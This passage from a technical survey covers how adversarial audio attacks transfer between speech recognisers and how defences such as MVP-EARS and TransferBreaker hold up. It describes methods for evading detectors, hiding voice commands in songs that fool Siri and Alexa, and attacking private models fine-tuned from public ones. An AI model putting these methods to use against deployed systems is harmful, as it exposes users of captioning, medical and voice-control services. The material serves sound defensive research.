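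*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, the 2026 study that alters speech features and rebuilds the audio with a vocoder, covers all three. Its attack on Whisper-small produced a WER of 75.4%. The same method produced a WER of 53.0% on undefended Whisper-large and, on two CTC models, 42.1% (wav2vec 2.0) and 39.8% (HuBERT). If a paper reports only "transfer success", the term could refer to any of these tests.

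### Early tests of targeted transfer

The largest early experiment found no transfer. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, varying only the random seed. They chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, and used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make individual copies output sentences such as "open the door". None of the resulting 17,243 adversarial examples produced its target on another copy, and the target wasn't even among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts.

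Using the same seed for every copy made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics cards, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run and can produce a different model. Nafez and colleagues also expect models to diverge even when their training data match, though they think the models still share some directions of attack. Nearly 240,000 louder examples, made with PGD, also failed to transfer. Abdullah and colleagues had some success only when the target sentence was the surrogate's second- or third-ranked transcription of the clean recording. Second-ranked targets transferred in 6.5% of cases with a quiet perturbation and 40% with a loud one, and third-ranked targets in 3% and 31%.

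These tests counted only exact copies of the attacker's sentence. Żelasko and colleagues also measured damage to the true transcript. They computed the masked targeted attack on their Espresso recogniser and fed the resulting audio to DeepSpeech 2. The WER against the target was 99.5%, so the attack failed to produce the attacker's sentence, but the WER against the speaker's words was 81.2%, compared with 10.9% on clean audio. Attacks computed on DeepSpeech 2 raised Espresso's WER against the speaker's words from 4.4% to 17.9%.

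Żelasko and colleagues suggest that loudness may explain the damage to DeepSpeech 2, because the attack on Espresso started with a cap of 0.75 and the attack on DeepSpeech 2 with 0.01. They don't report a test with random noise of matching strength, which would have settled the question. PGD attacks with a cap of 0.001 transferred weakly. DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 13.7% under the transferred attack and 46.4% under an attack on its own gradients. Espresso had WERs of 8.0% and 7.9% respectively, another sign that the white-box PGD attack on Espresso was poor.

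Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the reasons why targets rarely transfer. With DeepSpeech the rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a toy recogniser for nine spoken digits, with about 250,000 parameters. They trained five copies, attacked each one and tried the results on the other four. They then repeated this with one part of the design changed at a time:

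| Change to the toy recogniser | Targets that transferred (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| Trained layers replace hand-designed speech features | 60 |
| A convolutional network replaces the recurrent one | 88 |
| One label per recording instead of one character per frame | 99 |
| Larger vocabulary | 19 |
| Longer sequences of words | 4 |

Long targets are hard to transfer partly because researchers count an attack as successful only if the whole target appears in the transcript. If each word independently had an 80% chance of transferring to another model, a five-word command would transfer intact 33% of the time and a 15-word sentence less than 4% of the time, even though most of the attacker's words would still appear in the transcripts.

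### Self-supervised models

Many newer recognisers learn in two stages. In the first, called self-supervised training, the network learns to predict hidden parts of untranscribed speech from the rest. Researchers then fine-tune it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. Models of this kind include wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that targeted attacks transfer between self-supervised speech recognition models. They took 85 short LibriSpeech recordings and gave each a target sentence of similar length. The attack summed the losses of two surrogates, the large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and ran for 10,000 steps with the perturbation capped at 0.015, which gave an average SNR of 30 dB. They used a third model, Data2Vec-Base, only to choose which step's perturbation to keep.

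The table gives results for some of the models that were not used to create the attack. "Target score" is 100% minus the WER against the attacker's sentence, with a minimum of zero, so a score of 80.9% doesn't mean that 80.9% of the transcripts matched the attacker's sentence exactly. The last column caps the WER at 100%.

| Target model | Speech used for self-supervised training | Target score (%) | WER against true transcript (%) |
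|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Same audiobooks as the surrogates | 80.9 | 100 |
| Data2Vec-Large | LibriSpeech | 66 | 100 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | 50.7 | 100 |
| WavLM-Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7 | 100 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7 | 100 |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5 | 90.6 |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3 | 63.3 |

The last two models almost never output the attacker's words, so they would have counted as failed transfers in the 2020 experiments. But they still got most of the speaker's words wrong, even though random noise at the same level usually does little harm. A captioning service that relied on the lack of targeted transfer would not be protected from these recordings.

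Olivier and colleagues also trained versions of wav2vec 2.0 without the self-supervised stage. They scored these experiments by character. Unrelated sentences share some characters, so a score below about 20% means little. Attacks computed on the base model pretrained on LibriSpeech scored 45% on the large model with the same pretraining data, but only 8% on the two models without pretraining. Attacks in the opposite direction scored 2% to 4%.

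The models without pretraining were also less accurate, which could have explained their resistance to the attacks. To check this, Olivier and colleagues included a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on just 10 hours of transcribed speech. It had about the same WER as one of the models without pretraining, but attacks from larger pretrained models still scored 43% on it. Low accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain why the models without pretraining resisted the attacks.

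They suggest that predicting hidden audio forces different models to learn many of the same features, while models trained only to transcribe can succeed with various small subsets of them. An attack with a long target sentence depends on many features, so it transfers only if the two models share most of them. They didn't measure the overlap directly, but a second experiment fits the idea. With five small recognisers that had no self-supervised training, an attack that only had to add "But" before the correct transcript transferred 18% of the time on average.

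### A detector that relies on poor transfer

If an attack fools only one recogniser, comparing its transcript with those of other recognisers should expose the attack. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a detector called MVP-EARS. The detector runs the protected recogniser, DeepSpeech 0.1.0, alongside DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. It converts each transcript to a phonetic code so that words that sound alike count as similar. It then measures how closely the protected recogniser's transcript matches each of the other three, and a classifier uses the three similarity scores to label the recording as an attack or as benign.

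MVP-EARS correctly classified 99.88% of a set of 2,400 clean recordings and 2,400 targeted attacks. In one attack, the speaker said "I wish you wouldn't" but DeepSpeech 0.1.0 output "a sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's services transcribed the sentence correctly, and DeepSpeech 0.1.1 output "I wish you live". Accuracy was still 99.56% with DeepSpeech 0.1.1 as the only other recogniser, so even an update to the same program was enough to break these attacks.

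Zeng and colleagues thought transferable attacks might emerge, so they simulated them without making any audio. If an attack fools two recognisers, both output the attacker's sentence, so the similarity score between their outputs should look like one from a clean recording. The researchers therefore built each simulated attack from clean-recording scores for the recognisers it was meant to fool and real-attack scores for the others. A classifier trained on ordinary attacks caught 99.83% of simulated attacks that fooled the protected recogniser and one other. When the attacks fooled three of the four recognisers, it caught between 30% and 65%, depending on which three.

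Training on the simulated attacks raised accuracy to 97.22%, but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.04% to 3.47%. No training could help against an attack that fools all four, because every similarity score would then look normal. The detector would flag such attacks only as often as it flags clean recordings.

An untargeted attack could transfer to all four recognisers and still trigger the detector, because each recogniser might output different wrong words. Zeng and colleagues tested this with random noise at an SNR of −6 dB, which has twice the amplitude of the speech. The detector caught more than 90% of these recordings, but this is weak evidence that it would catch quiet perturbations that an attacker has optimised.

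### Attacks that overfit the surrogate

A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new data. An attack can overfit to its surrogate in a similar way, by relying on patterns that cause errors only in that model. Running the attack for more steps makes this worse, because it keeps improving on the surrogate after it has stopped improving on other models.

Olivier and colleagues found that a single setting could determine whether an attack transferred. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and they left it on in the surrogate while computing their attacks. Without dropout, the attack succeeded faster on the surrogate, but in their example it no longer transferred to any other model. An evaluator who tuned the attack only for speed and quietness on the surrogate would turn dropout off, and every other system would then appear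 robust.

A transfer test can greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to disrupt the recognition of live speech. The network takes the first few seconds of a sentence and a language model's forecast of the next words, then generates three seconds of noise at an SNR of 20 dB. At its best setting, the version trained against wav2vec 2.0 Large raised that model's WER from 2% to 35.6% and HuBERT-Large's to 19.1%. The version trained against HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's WER to only 12.0%.

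With the noise made for wav2vec 2.0, however, Whisper-small's WER stayed within about 1.5 points of its clean rate of 4%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's architecture and training, and conclude that such perturbations are ineffective on it. That may be true of these perturbations, but Whisper-small isn't robust, since PGD computed on Whisper-small itself gave a WER of 61.1% in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. A useless filter in front of Whisper-small would therefore have appeared to work almost perfectly if it had been tested with the wav2vec 2.0 noise.

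### Making attacks transfer better

Most remedies try to stop the attack from relying on a single model's quirks. With $K$ surrogates and a random change $T_r$ to the audio, such as added noise or a small shift in time, an untargeted attack can maximise

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_r\big[L_k(T_r(x+\delta),\, y)\big],$$

where $L_k$ is the loss of surrogate $k$ and $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over the random changes. A perturbation scores well only if it harms several models and survives small disturbances. Leaving dropout on has a similar effect, since each step then attacks a slightly different version of the surrogate.

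Momentum, described earlier for PGD, favours directions that raise the loss over many steps. VMI-FGSM adds a correction based on gradients at random points near the current recording, which gives less weight to directions that help at only one point. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, adding this correction to momentum barely changed the WER on the undefended surrogate, from 77.7% to 78.8%, but doubled the average WER on four adversarially trained versions of the same model, from 17% to 34%. Success on the surrogate was therefore a poor guide to which attack would transfer better.

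*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ZQ-Attack, a targeted attack that combines an ensemble with random noise to hide commands in songs. The ensemble consists of four small public surrogates, two based mainly on convolutions and two on Transformers. The attack starts with synthetic speech of the command and searches for the position in the song where this speech can be quietest while all four surrogates still output the command.

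The attack then goes through the surrogates in random order. At each one, it averages the gradients for the starting perturbation and for the versions already produced on earlier surrogates. After the last surrogate, it combines the four results into a new starting perturbation and repeats the process. It keeps only recordings that all four surrogates transcribe as the command. The loss also rewards similarity to the spoken command in a standard set of speech features, and the cap on the perturbation at each sample rises and falls with the loudness of the song.

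ZQ-Attack, by Fang and colleagues, succeeded for all ten commands on speech services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average SNR of 21.9 dB. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded for none. ZQ-Attack also worked for every command on 16 open-source recognisers, but ten of those were larger versions of the surrogates. The other six, including four sizes of Whisper, are better evidence of transfer between designs. The attack also worked for every command on Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa when played from a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away, at an SNR of 15.8 dB.

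A command counted as a success if at least one recording of it worked. On Siri and Alexa, the researchers made ten recordings of each command and played each recording up to three times. On average, 6.6 of the ten worked. The 100% success rate would therefore be lower for an attacker who can use only one recording.

ZQ-Attack worked for 81% of commands on average even with a single surrogate, so the ensemble isn't the only reason for its success. The average rose to 99% with two surrogates and 100% with four, and the extra surrogates also made the perturbation 5.4 dB quieter. The starting point probably matters a great deal, since a recogniser may simply be picking up the faint spoken command. Playing each target the song with the unoptimised command at the same SNR would test this.

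Listeners could sometimes hear the commands too. The 38 participants reported background speech in 15% of responses when the songs played through a laptop speaker and 46% when they played through headphones. After a second hearing, participants recognised 4% of the commands through the speaker and 23% through headphones.

ZQ-Attack also evaded a detector based on MVP-EARS, which checks whether several recognisers agree on a recording. Fang and colleagues tested the detector with two, three and four recognisers, and for every command at least one recording got past it on each of the four services. The choice of recognisers matters more than their number. If they are the attacker's own surrogates, they are certain to agree, because the attack discards any recording on which they don't.

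### The feature-vocoder attack

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tries another remedy, which is to perturb a description of the speech instead of its samples. An encoder $E$, the self-supervised model WavLM-Large, turns the recording into a table of features. The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the table, and a vocoder $V$ turns the result back into sound:

$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_F \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|_F.$$

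The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the perturbation may be up to 10% as large as the features. The attack takes 50 gradient steps to raise Whisper-small's loss on the correct transcript. Penalties discourage both extra energy above 6 kHz and features that change abruptly over time. Each recording takes about ten seconds to make on one graphics card.

The main test uses defended versions of Whisper-small, so the surrogate is an undefended copy of the target. Four versions went through different forms of adversarial training, abbreviated CE-AT, DT-AT, DMW and TI. The other four use preprocessing, namely a low-pass filter, WaveGuard's distortion, the AudioPure purifier and a vote between numerical precisions (PVP). These are the WERs in per cent on LibriSpeech:

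| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Muting Whisper | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 61.06 | 78.84 | 99.52 | 75.43 |
| CE-AT | 5.72 | 8.69 | 30.29 | 6.11 | 71.26 |
| DT-AT | 5.70 | 8.13 | 30.91 | 6.09 | 67.23 |
| DMW | 5.86 | 9.61 | 34.48 | 5.94 | 70.61 |
| TI | 5.81 | 9.80 | 39.14 | 6.04 | 70.63 |
| Low-pass filter | 6.45 | 16.28 | 42.04 | 7.52 | 68.39 |
| WaveGuard | 6.76 | 15.47 | 55.36 | 7.62 | 57.03 |
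| AudioPure | 6.17 | 8.38 | 42.38 | 6.80 | 70.86 |
| PVP vote | 4.80 | 45.62 | 78.34 | 79.52 | 78.60 |

Muting Whisper puts the same short sound in front of every recording to make Whisper output nothing.

CE-AT has a WER of 5.72% without an attack and 8.69% under PGD, but 30.29% under VMI-FGSM and 71.26% under the feature attack. Testing with PGD alone would therefore make the defence look almost completely successful. The VMI-FGSM result more directly challenges a claim of robustness to waveform noise, because VMI-FGSM, like PGD, adds noise to the waveform. The feature attack makes a kind of change outside the scope of a defence against small waveform noise, but someone trying to evade a transcript filter could still use it.

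The feature attack does much better than VMI-FGSM against adversarial training and AudioPure, but almost no better against WaveGuard or the PVP vote. Rebuilding speech with a vocoder could also cause errors, so the study ran the procedure without the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser. WER was only 6.6%, which rules out the vocoder as the main cause of the errors.

The choice of WavLM as the encoder may have helped the attack transfer to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The attack takes gradients only from Whisper-small and the vocoder, but it works on WavLM's features. WavLM is closely related to both targets, and attacks transfer readily between self-supervised models. Testing the attack with an unrelated encoder would show how much this choice helped.

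In a small test, the researchers played 100 attacked recordings through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them with smartphones. WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean recordings played and re-recorded the same way.

### Matching attacks by sound quality

The study limited attacks by predicted sound quality because a cap on the change to each sample makes no sense for audio that a vocoder has rebuilt. For each attack, it tried several settings on separate recordings and discarded any that scored below 2.5 on any of three networks that predict listeners' ratings (DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS). From the rest, it picked the setting that caused the most errors on the surrogate. It made this choice without using the defended models, as a transfer test requires.

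The attacks had to meet the same minimum quality score, but their actual scores differed. PGD's chosen setting scored between 2.8 and 3.3 on the three networks, well above the minimum. It used a cap of 0.02, the largest on the list, so a larger cap might have produced a stronger attack. VMI-FGSM scored just over 2.5 on two of the networks, so part of the gap between it and PGD may come from extra noise rather than better transfer. The feature attack scored 3.0 to 3.6, close to clean speech at 3.1 to 3.8, so louder noise can't explain its lead.

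These networks don't use the original recording, so smooth, natural speech from a vocoder can score well even if the voice or the words have changed. Only listeners can rule out such changes. Ten volunteers each heard 100 pairs of clean and attacked recordings and judged 86% indistinguishable. When they heard 100 attacked recordings without the clean versions, they found no noticeable distortion in 92%. They transcribed the attacked speech with a WER of 5.47%.

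The transcription result is the most useful, since it shows that people still understood the words Whisper got wrong. The other two figures lack a baseline, because the study reports no results for pairs of identical clips or for clean clips in the single-clip test. In the listening test by Qin and colleagues, people judged identical clips to be identical only 85% of the time, so 86% could mean the change is inaudible. It could also mean these volunteers weren't listening for small differences.

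### Error rates below the clean rate

The study repeated the experiment on AISHELL-1, a Mandarin corpus, with a version of Whisper-small fine-tuned on Mandarin as the surrogate. Five of the character error rates under attack are lower than the rate without an attack. All five are in these rows, which also include SlothSpeech, an attack designed to slow recognisers down:

| Defence | No attack (%) | PGD (%) | Muting Whisper (%) | SlothSpeech (%) |
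|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | 10.03 | 26.30 | 6.74 | 36.04 |
| WaveGuard | 7.74 | 12.67 | 6.89 | 31.92 |
| AudioPure | 27.67 | 26.71 | 5.96 | 20.24 |

Small drops like WaveGuard's can happen by chance when an attack has no real effect. AudioPure's drop from 27.67% to 5.96% is far too large to be chance, and taken literally it would mean the attack removed almost four fifths of the errors.

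A reader who finds such an entry should first check whether both figures come from the same recordings, with the same text normalisation and decoder settings, and whether the attacked files went through the defence at all. The undefended model's clean error rate was 6.29%, so an attacked rate of 5.96% is about what one would expect if Muting Whisper had no effect and the purifier never ran. The clean rate of 27.67% could also be wrong. A few looping transcripts can inflate an error rate, and AudioPure adds random noise, so repeating the clean test with fresh noise would show whether that figure is typical. On English, AudioPure raised the clean rate only from 4.75% to 6.17%. A misprint is also possible.

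Whether the reported clean rate is correct affects how much harm the other attacks seem to do. Under the feature attack, the Mandarin recogniser with AudioPure had a character error rate of 69.92%. That is 42 points above the reported clean rate, but would be about 64 points above a clean rate of 6%. The English results don't have this problem, since no attack on LibriSpeech produced an error rate below the clean rate for the same defence.

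## Attacks transferred from the public model a system was fine-tuned from

Transfer attacks work best when the surrogate resembles the target. When an organisation fine-tunes a public speech recogniser and keeps the fine-tuned model private, attackers can use the public original as a very close surrogate.

### A private model with a public parent

Fine-tuning is popular because it takes little data. OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo* was downloaded about 7.8 million times in one month, and its model page mentions a guide to fine-tuning Whisper with as little as five hours of transcribed speech.

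Fortune (2024) reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla that drafts notes from medical appointments. Amid public discussion of Whisper's invented text, Nabla (2024) said it had spent three years and $5 million on its own model, using 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. It also confirmed that the model is based on Whisper, so an attacker knows which public model to start from. Nabla's software checks each fact in a draft note against the transcript, but that check is unlikely to catch an error in the transcript itself, though the doctor who reviews the note might.

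Nafez and colleagues designed TransferBreaker to attack private systems fine-tuned from a public model. Their basic attacker has a recording, its correct transcript and the public model. The attacker computes a perturbation that raises the public model's loss and is at least 27 dB quieter than the speech, then submits the altered file to the private system without having queried it before.

Researchers had already found this weakness in image models. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports that models inherit weaknesses from the public models they are built on. A fine-tuned model often does a different task from the original, so the attack in *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) disturbs the public model's internal representations instead of aiming for a particular wrong answer. In speech recognition, both models usually turn audio into text, so the attacker can use the ordinary training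 loss.

Differences between models were the main obstacle to transfer in the last section, where noise made for wav2vec 2.0 barely affected Whisper. Xie and colleagues attribute the transfer they did find, between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, to similar input layers, frame-by-frame decoding and similar self-supervised training. Fine-tuning removes this obstacle because a fine-tuned model normally has the same architecture as its parent and starts from the same parameters.

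### How much protection fine-tuning gives

Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models (Whisper-Medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B) on about 30 hours of speech in each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Without a defence, the 12 fine-tuned recognisers had an average WER of 16.4% on clean speech and 92.6% under attack. Their individual rates under attack ranged from 68.4% to 110.0%.

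Loudness doesn't explain these errors. The attack raised the WER of the Polish Whisper-Medium from 9.6% to 86.7%, while babble noise at 15 dB, with about four times the attack's amplitude, raised it only to 12.9%.

Nafez and colleagues somewhat overstate the strength of the transferred attack when they describe it as nearly as strong as a white-box one. The attack produced an average word error rate of 136.0% and an average character error rate of 75.2% on the public models, compared with 92.6% and 48.3% on the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning alone therefore reduced the character error rate by about a third, though the remaining errors would still make most transcripts useless.

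More fine-tuning barely helped against transferred attacks. In a separate experiment, Whisper-Medium and wav2vec 2.0 were fine-tuned on 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament and tested along the way. Clean WER improved steadily, but between 30 and 1,000 hours, WER under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

They conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental and doesn't come from having too little data. The experiment supports this only for one pass through the data in one language. A higher learning rate or many more passes might move a model further from its parent. Nabla's 7,000 hours are well beyond the range tested, but the slow improvement up to 1,000 hours gives little reason to expect that 7,000 would make a model safe.

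### The defence

Standard adversarial training computes its attacks on the model being trained, so the attacks change as the model learns. TransferBreaker computes half of its training attacks on the public model, which stays fixed, so the defender trains on the attacks that the basic attacker would use.

The other half of the attacks mix the gradients of both models. Each takes ten steps, and the weight on the private model's gradient rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. The resulting perturbations tend to work on both models, which should make them resemble attacks from an unfamiliar surrogate.

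A penalty also discourages the perturbation from shifting the private model's internal representation of the speech. The full training loss is

$$L(f_t(x), y) + 4\,L(f_t(x+\delta), y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $f_t$ is the private model, $h_t$ is the output of its encoder, $h_b$ is the output of the public model's encoder and $d$ is the number of values in that output. The first two terms reward correct transcripts of clean and attacked speech. The third keeps the encoder's output for attacked speech close to what the public model produces for the clean recording.

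With TransferBreaker, the average WER under the public-model attack was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial training. The average WER on clean audio was 18.9%, so the attack added only about nine points.

### What the attacker gains from knowing more

The 27.8% that the abstract gives as its main result applies only to an attacker who uses the public model unchanged. To simulate an attacker who knows the defence, Nafez and colleagues trained an imitation of the private system on Multilingual LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobooks. They also trained another on the private system's own data, changing only the random seed, and attacked the private system directly. The table gives the WERs, in per cent, of systems defended with TransferBreaker.

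| Model used to compute the attack | Whisper-Medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper-Medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | 12.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Public model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Imitation trained on audiobooks | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Imitation trained on the system's data | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The private system itself | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

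The pattern from the first section's Polish example holds in all four columns. Knowing the defence procedure closes more than half of the gap between the public-model and white-box results. Access to the private training data adds only four or five points.

Building an imitation also takes few resources. The code for TransferBreaker is public, and training a defended Whisper-Medium on about 30 hours of Polish took 20.8 hours on one consumer graphics card. However, the attacker must know or guess which public model and which defence the organisation used.

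Even attacks transferred from the imitation trained on the same data fall eight or nine points short of the white-box attack. Nafez and colleagues infer that separate training runs produce models different enough to weaken transfer. If so, keeping the parameters private gives some protection even when the attacker knows everything else. But each figure comes from a single imitation, and an attacker who trained several with different seeds might close part of the gap.

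Across six combinations of model and language, all in Polish or Portuguese, this knowledge raised the average WER by about 19 points, from 24.0% with the public-model attack to 43.1% with the attack through an audiobook-trained imitation. The averages in the paper suggest a rise of only about 15 points, because its 27.8% average for the public-model attack also includes Arabic, which has high error rates even on clean speech.

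### How the ranking of defences reverses

Nafez and colleagues also tested simpler forms of training, including one that uses only attacks on the public model. These are the WERs for Whisper-Medium in Polish. A dash marks a combination without a published figure.

| Training | Clean (%) | Attack on public model (%) | Attack on imitation (%) | White-box attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9 | 44.0 | – | 57.0 |
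| Public-model attacks only | 11.0 | 22.4 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Public-model attacks and penalty | 10.8 | 19.5 | 56.6 | – |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 24.2 | 44.1 | 57.5 |

Training only on public-model attacks performs about twice as well as standard training when the attacker uses the public model, but nearly nine points worse under a white-box attack. The same reversal occurs for wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and for both models in Portuguese. Training on public-model attacks with the penalty would be the best choice in the table if only the public-model attack were tested, with a WER of 19.5%. A white-box attack raises that system's WER to 56.6%, more than 12 points above TransferBreaker's.

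The reversal happens because the training and test attacks both use gradients of the same fixed public model and nearly the same algorithm. The defended model has learned to withstand the kind of perturbation that this public model produces. It hasn't simply memorised the test examples, because the training and test recordings are different.

For a small perturbation, a model's loss rises by roughly $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the audio. An attack on the public model uses that model's gradient $g_b$, so it adds about $\delta_b = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_b)$, whatever the private model has learned. Training on such attacks reduces $g \cdot \delta_b$. A white-box attacker instead uses the private model's own gradient and raises the loss by about

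$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries. Standard adversarial training tries to reduce this larger quantity.

Suppose a recording has two samples, an attack can change each by at most 1, and the attack on the public model raises both by 1. A private model trained on that attack might have the loss gradient (3, −3), so the attack changes its loss by 3 − 3 = 0. A white-box attacker would raise the first sample and lower the second, which raises the loss by 3 + 3 = 6. A model from standard training might have the gradient (1, 1), so both kinds of attack raise its loss by 2. The first model is therefore more robust than the second to the public-model attack but less robust to a white-box attack.

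Public-model training gives some general protection, though less than the public-model test suggests. After this training, the model's WER under white-box attack was 65.8%, well below the undefended model's 86.7% under a weaker transfer attack.

Undertraining doesn't explain why standard training did badly in that test. TransferBreaker uses more computation, taking about 1.8 times as long per pass through the data, but when Nafez and colleagues doubled the number of passes for standard training, its WER under the public-model attack fell only from 44.0% to 41.5%.

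### The same trade-off in image classifiers

Training on attacks from fixed models is an old idea. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The baseline was adversarial training with single-step attacks on the model itself. For one classifier, adding attacks from three fixed models lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but raised the error rate under a single-step white-box attack from 26.6% to 43.3%.

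The fixed models helped in that experiment. A classifier that trains on its own single-step attacks can learn to weaken those attacks instead of learning to withstand strong ones. Transferred attacks harmed the classifier without the fixed models more than the white-box attack did, which is a sign of gradient masking. Nafez and colleagues got a more reassuring result, with white-box attacks causing more errors than any of the transferred attacks on the same defended system.

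Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend image classifiers against attackers who have public models but can't train their own. On ImageNet, their classifier kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best conventional adversarial training. White-box PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. They present the method only for systems whose parameters stay secret, and they warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and might bypass the defence.

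Their test covered more public models. For ImageNet they trained against three but tested attacks from 24, using 11 algorithms on each. Accuracy fell from 70.6% under attacks like those in training to 63.0% under the worst of all the attacks. The main test of TransferBreaker uses the same public model for training and testing. That model is the obvious choice for an attacker, but another size of Whisper, or several public models at once, might produce perturbations that the defended system handles less well. However, Nafez and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains an imitation of the system, which the PubDef threat model rules out.

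### Stronger transfer attacks

A weak attack algorithm could also have caused the low WER in the main test, so Nafez and colleagues compared eight algorithms, all computed on the public model and limited to 27 dB. Their main attack is the 50-step PGD described earlier, with momentum and an adaptive step size. The others include plain PGD with 1,000 steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack, an adapted AutoAttack and four methods designed to improve transfer.

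Three of those four beat the main attack in all six combinations of model and language. SAGO concentrates the perturbation where someone is speaking. M-DI² makes a small random change to the audio at every step, such as a time shift, a slight pitch change or filtering, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact details. APGD+DI combines the same random changes with the main attack and was strongest in five of the six cases. Plain PGD was strongest in the sixth, Whisper-Medium in Portuguese.

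| Defended model | Main attack, WER (%) | Strongest of eight, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium, Polish | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Polish | 24.8 | 26.3 |
| MMS-1B, Polish | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| Whisper-Medium, Portuguese | 21.7 | 25.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| MMS-1B, Portuguese | 23.1 | 25.7 |

Taking the strongest attack in each row raises the average by about two points, so the headline figure was slightly too low but not misleading about this kind of attacker. Choosing a better surrogate matters far more than choosing a better algorithm. For the Polish Whisper-Medium, the best algorithm added 1.8 points to the main attack's result, while using the audiobook-trained imitation as the surrogate added 19.9.

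Nafez and colleagues also strengthened the imitation attack by saving six versions of the imitation from different stages of its training and looking for perturbations that worked on all of them. This took about 12 times as much computation. On the three Polish systems, the stronger attack raised the WER by only 1.9 to 2.3 points, for example from 44.1% to 46.4% for Whisper-Medium. Systems trained only on public-model attacks had much higher WERs under the same attack, between 51.4% and 60.2%.

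These results are good evidence that TransferBreaker beats public-model training against informed attackers. They are weaker evidence that 46.4% is close to the maximum, because the six versions came from one training run and probably share many quirks. Six imitations trained separately on different data would be a harder test.

### Is full access realistic?

Nafez and colleagues argue that the white-box result shouldn't be decisive, because an attacker with only the public model and one with every parameter are both idealised extremes. Most attackers of private systems would fall somewhere between them. This is a fair reason not to treat 57.5% as the expected WER of a well-guarded cloud service, but it applies equally to the 27.8%, which comes from the other extreme.

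TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training nearly disappears under attacks through an imitation, where its average WER was 43.1%, against 45.0% for standard training. Under white-box attacks, their WERs were within 0.6 points of each other in each of the four comparisons, and standard training was slightly ahead in three. TransferBreaker still seems the better choice for this setting, since it does much better against the least informed attacker and about as well against the others, and its average clean WER is lower (18.9% against 20.3%). But most of its measured benefit depends on the attacker not knowing about it or not training an imitation.

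Whether an attacker could realistically have full access to a model depends on where it runs. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that attackers can extract the parameters of a model that a company ships to its users. Nafez and colleagues mention voice controls in cars as a safety-critical use of speech recognition. If the car runs the recogniser itself, a buyer may be able to copy the parameters, which would make the white-box figure the relevant one.

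Even a cloud service may face query attacks, which the TransferBreaker threat model excludes. Results on images give some reason for concern. On CIFAR-10, a query attack with 1,000 attempts per image cut PubDef's accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%, while a model given conventional adversarial training kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to PubDef's inputs raised its accuracy under attack to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.9%. An organisation that relies on private parameters therefore also needs some way to limit, detect or disrupt repeated queries.

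### Gaps in the evidence

The white-box figures need the most caution because they come from a single 50-step attack. Nafez and colleagues compared eight algorithms only on transferred attacks. A longer attack could break the near-tie between TransferBreaker and standard training, as it did for two of the defences Joshi and colleagues tested.

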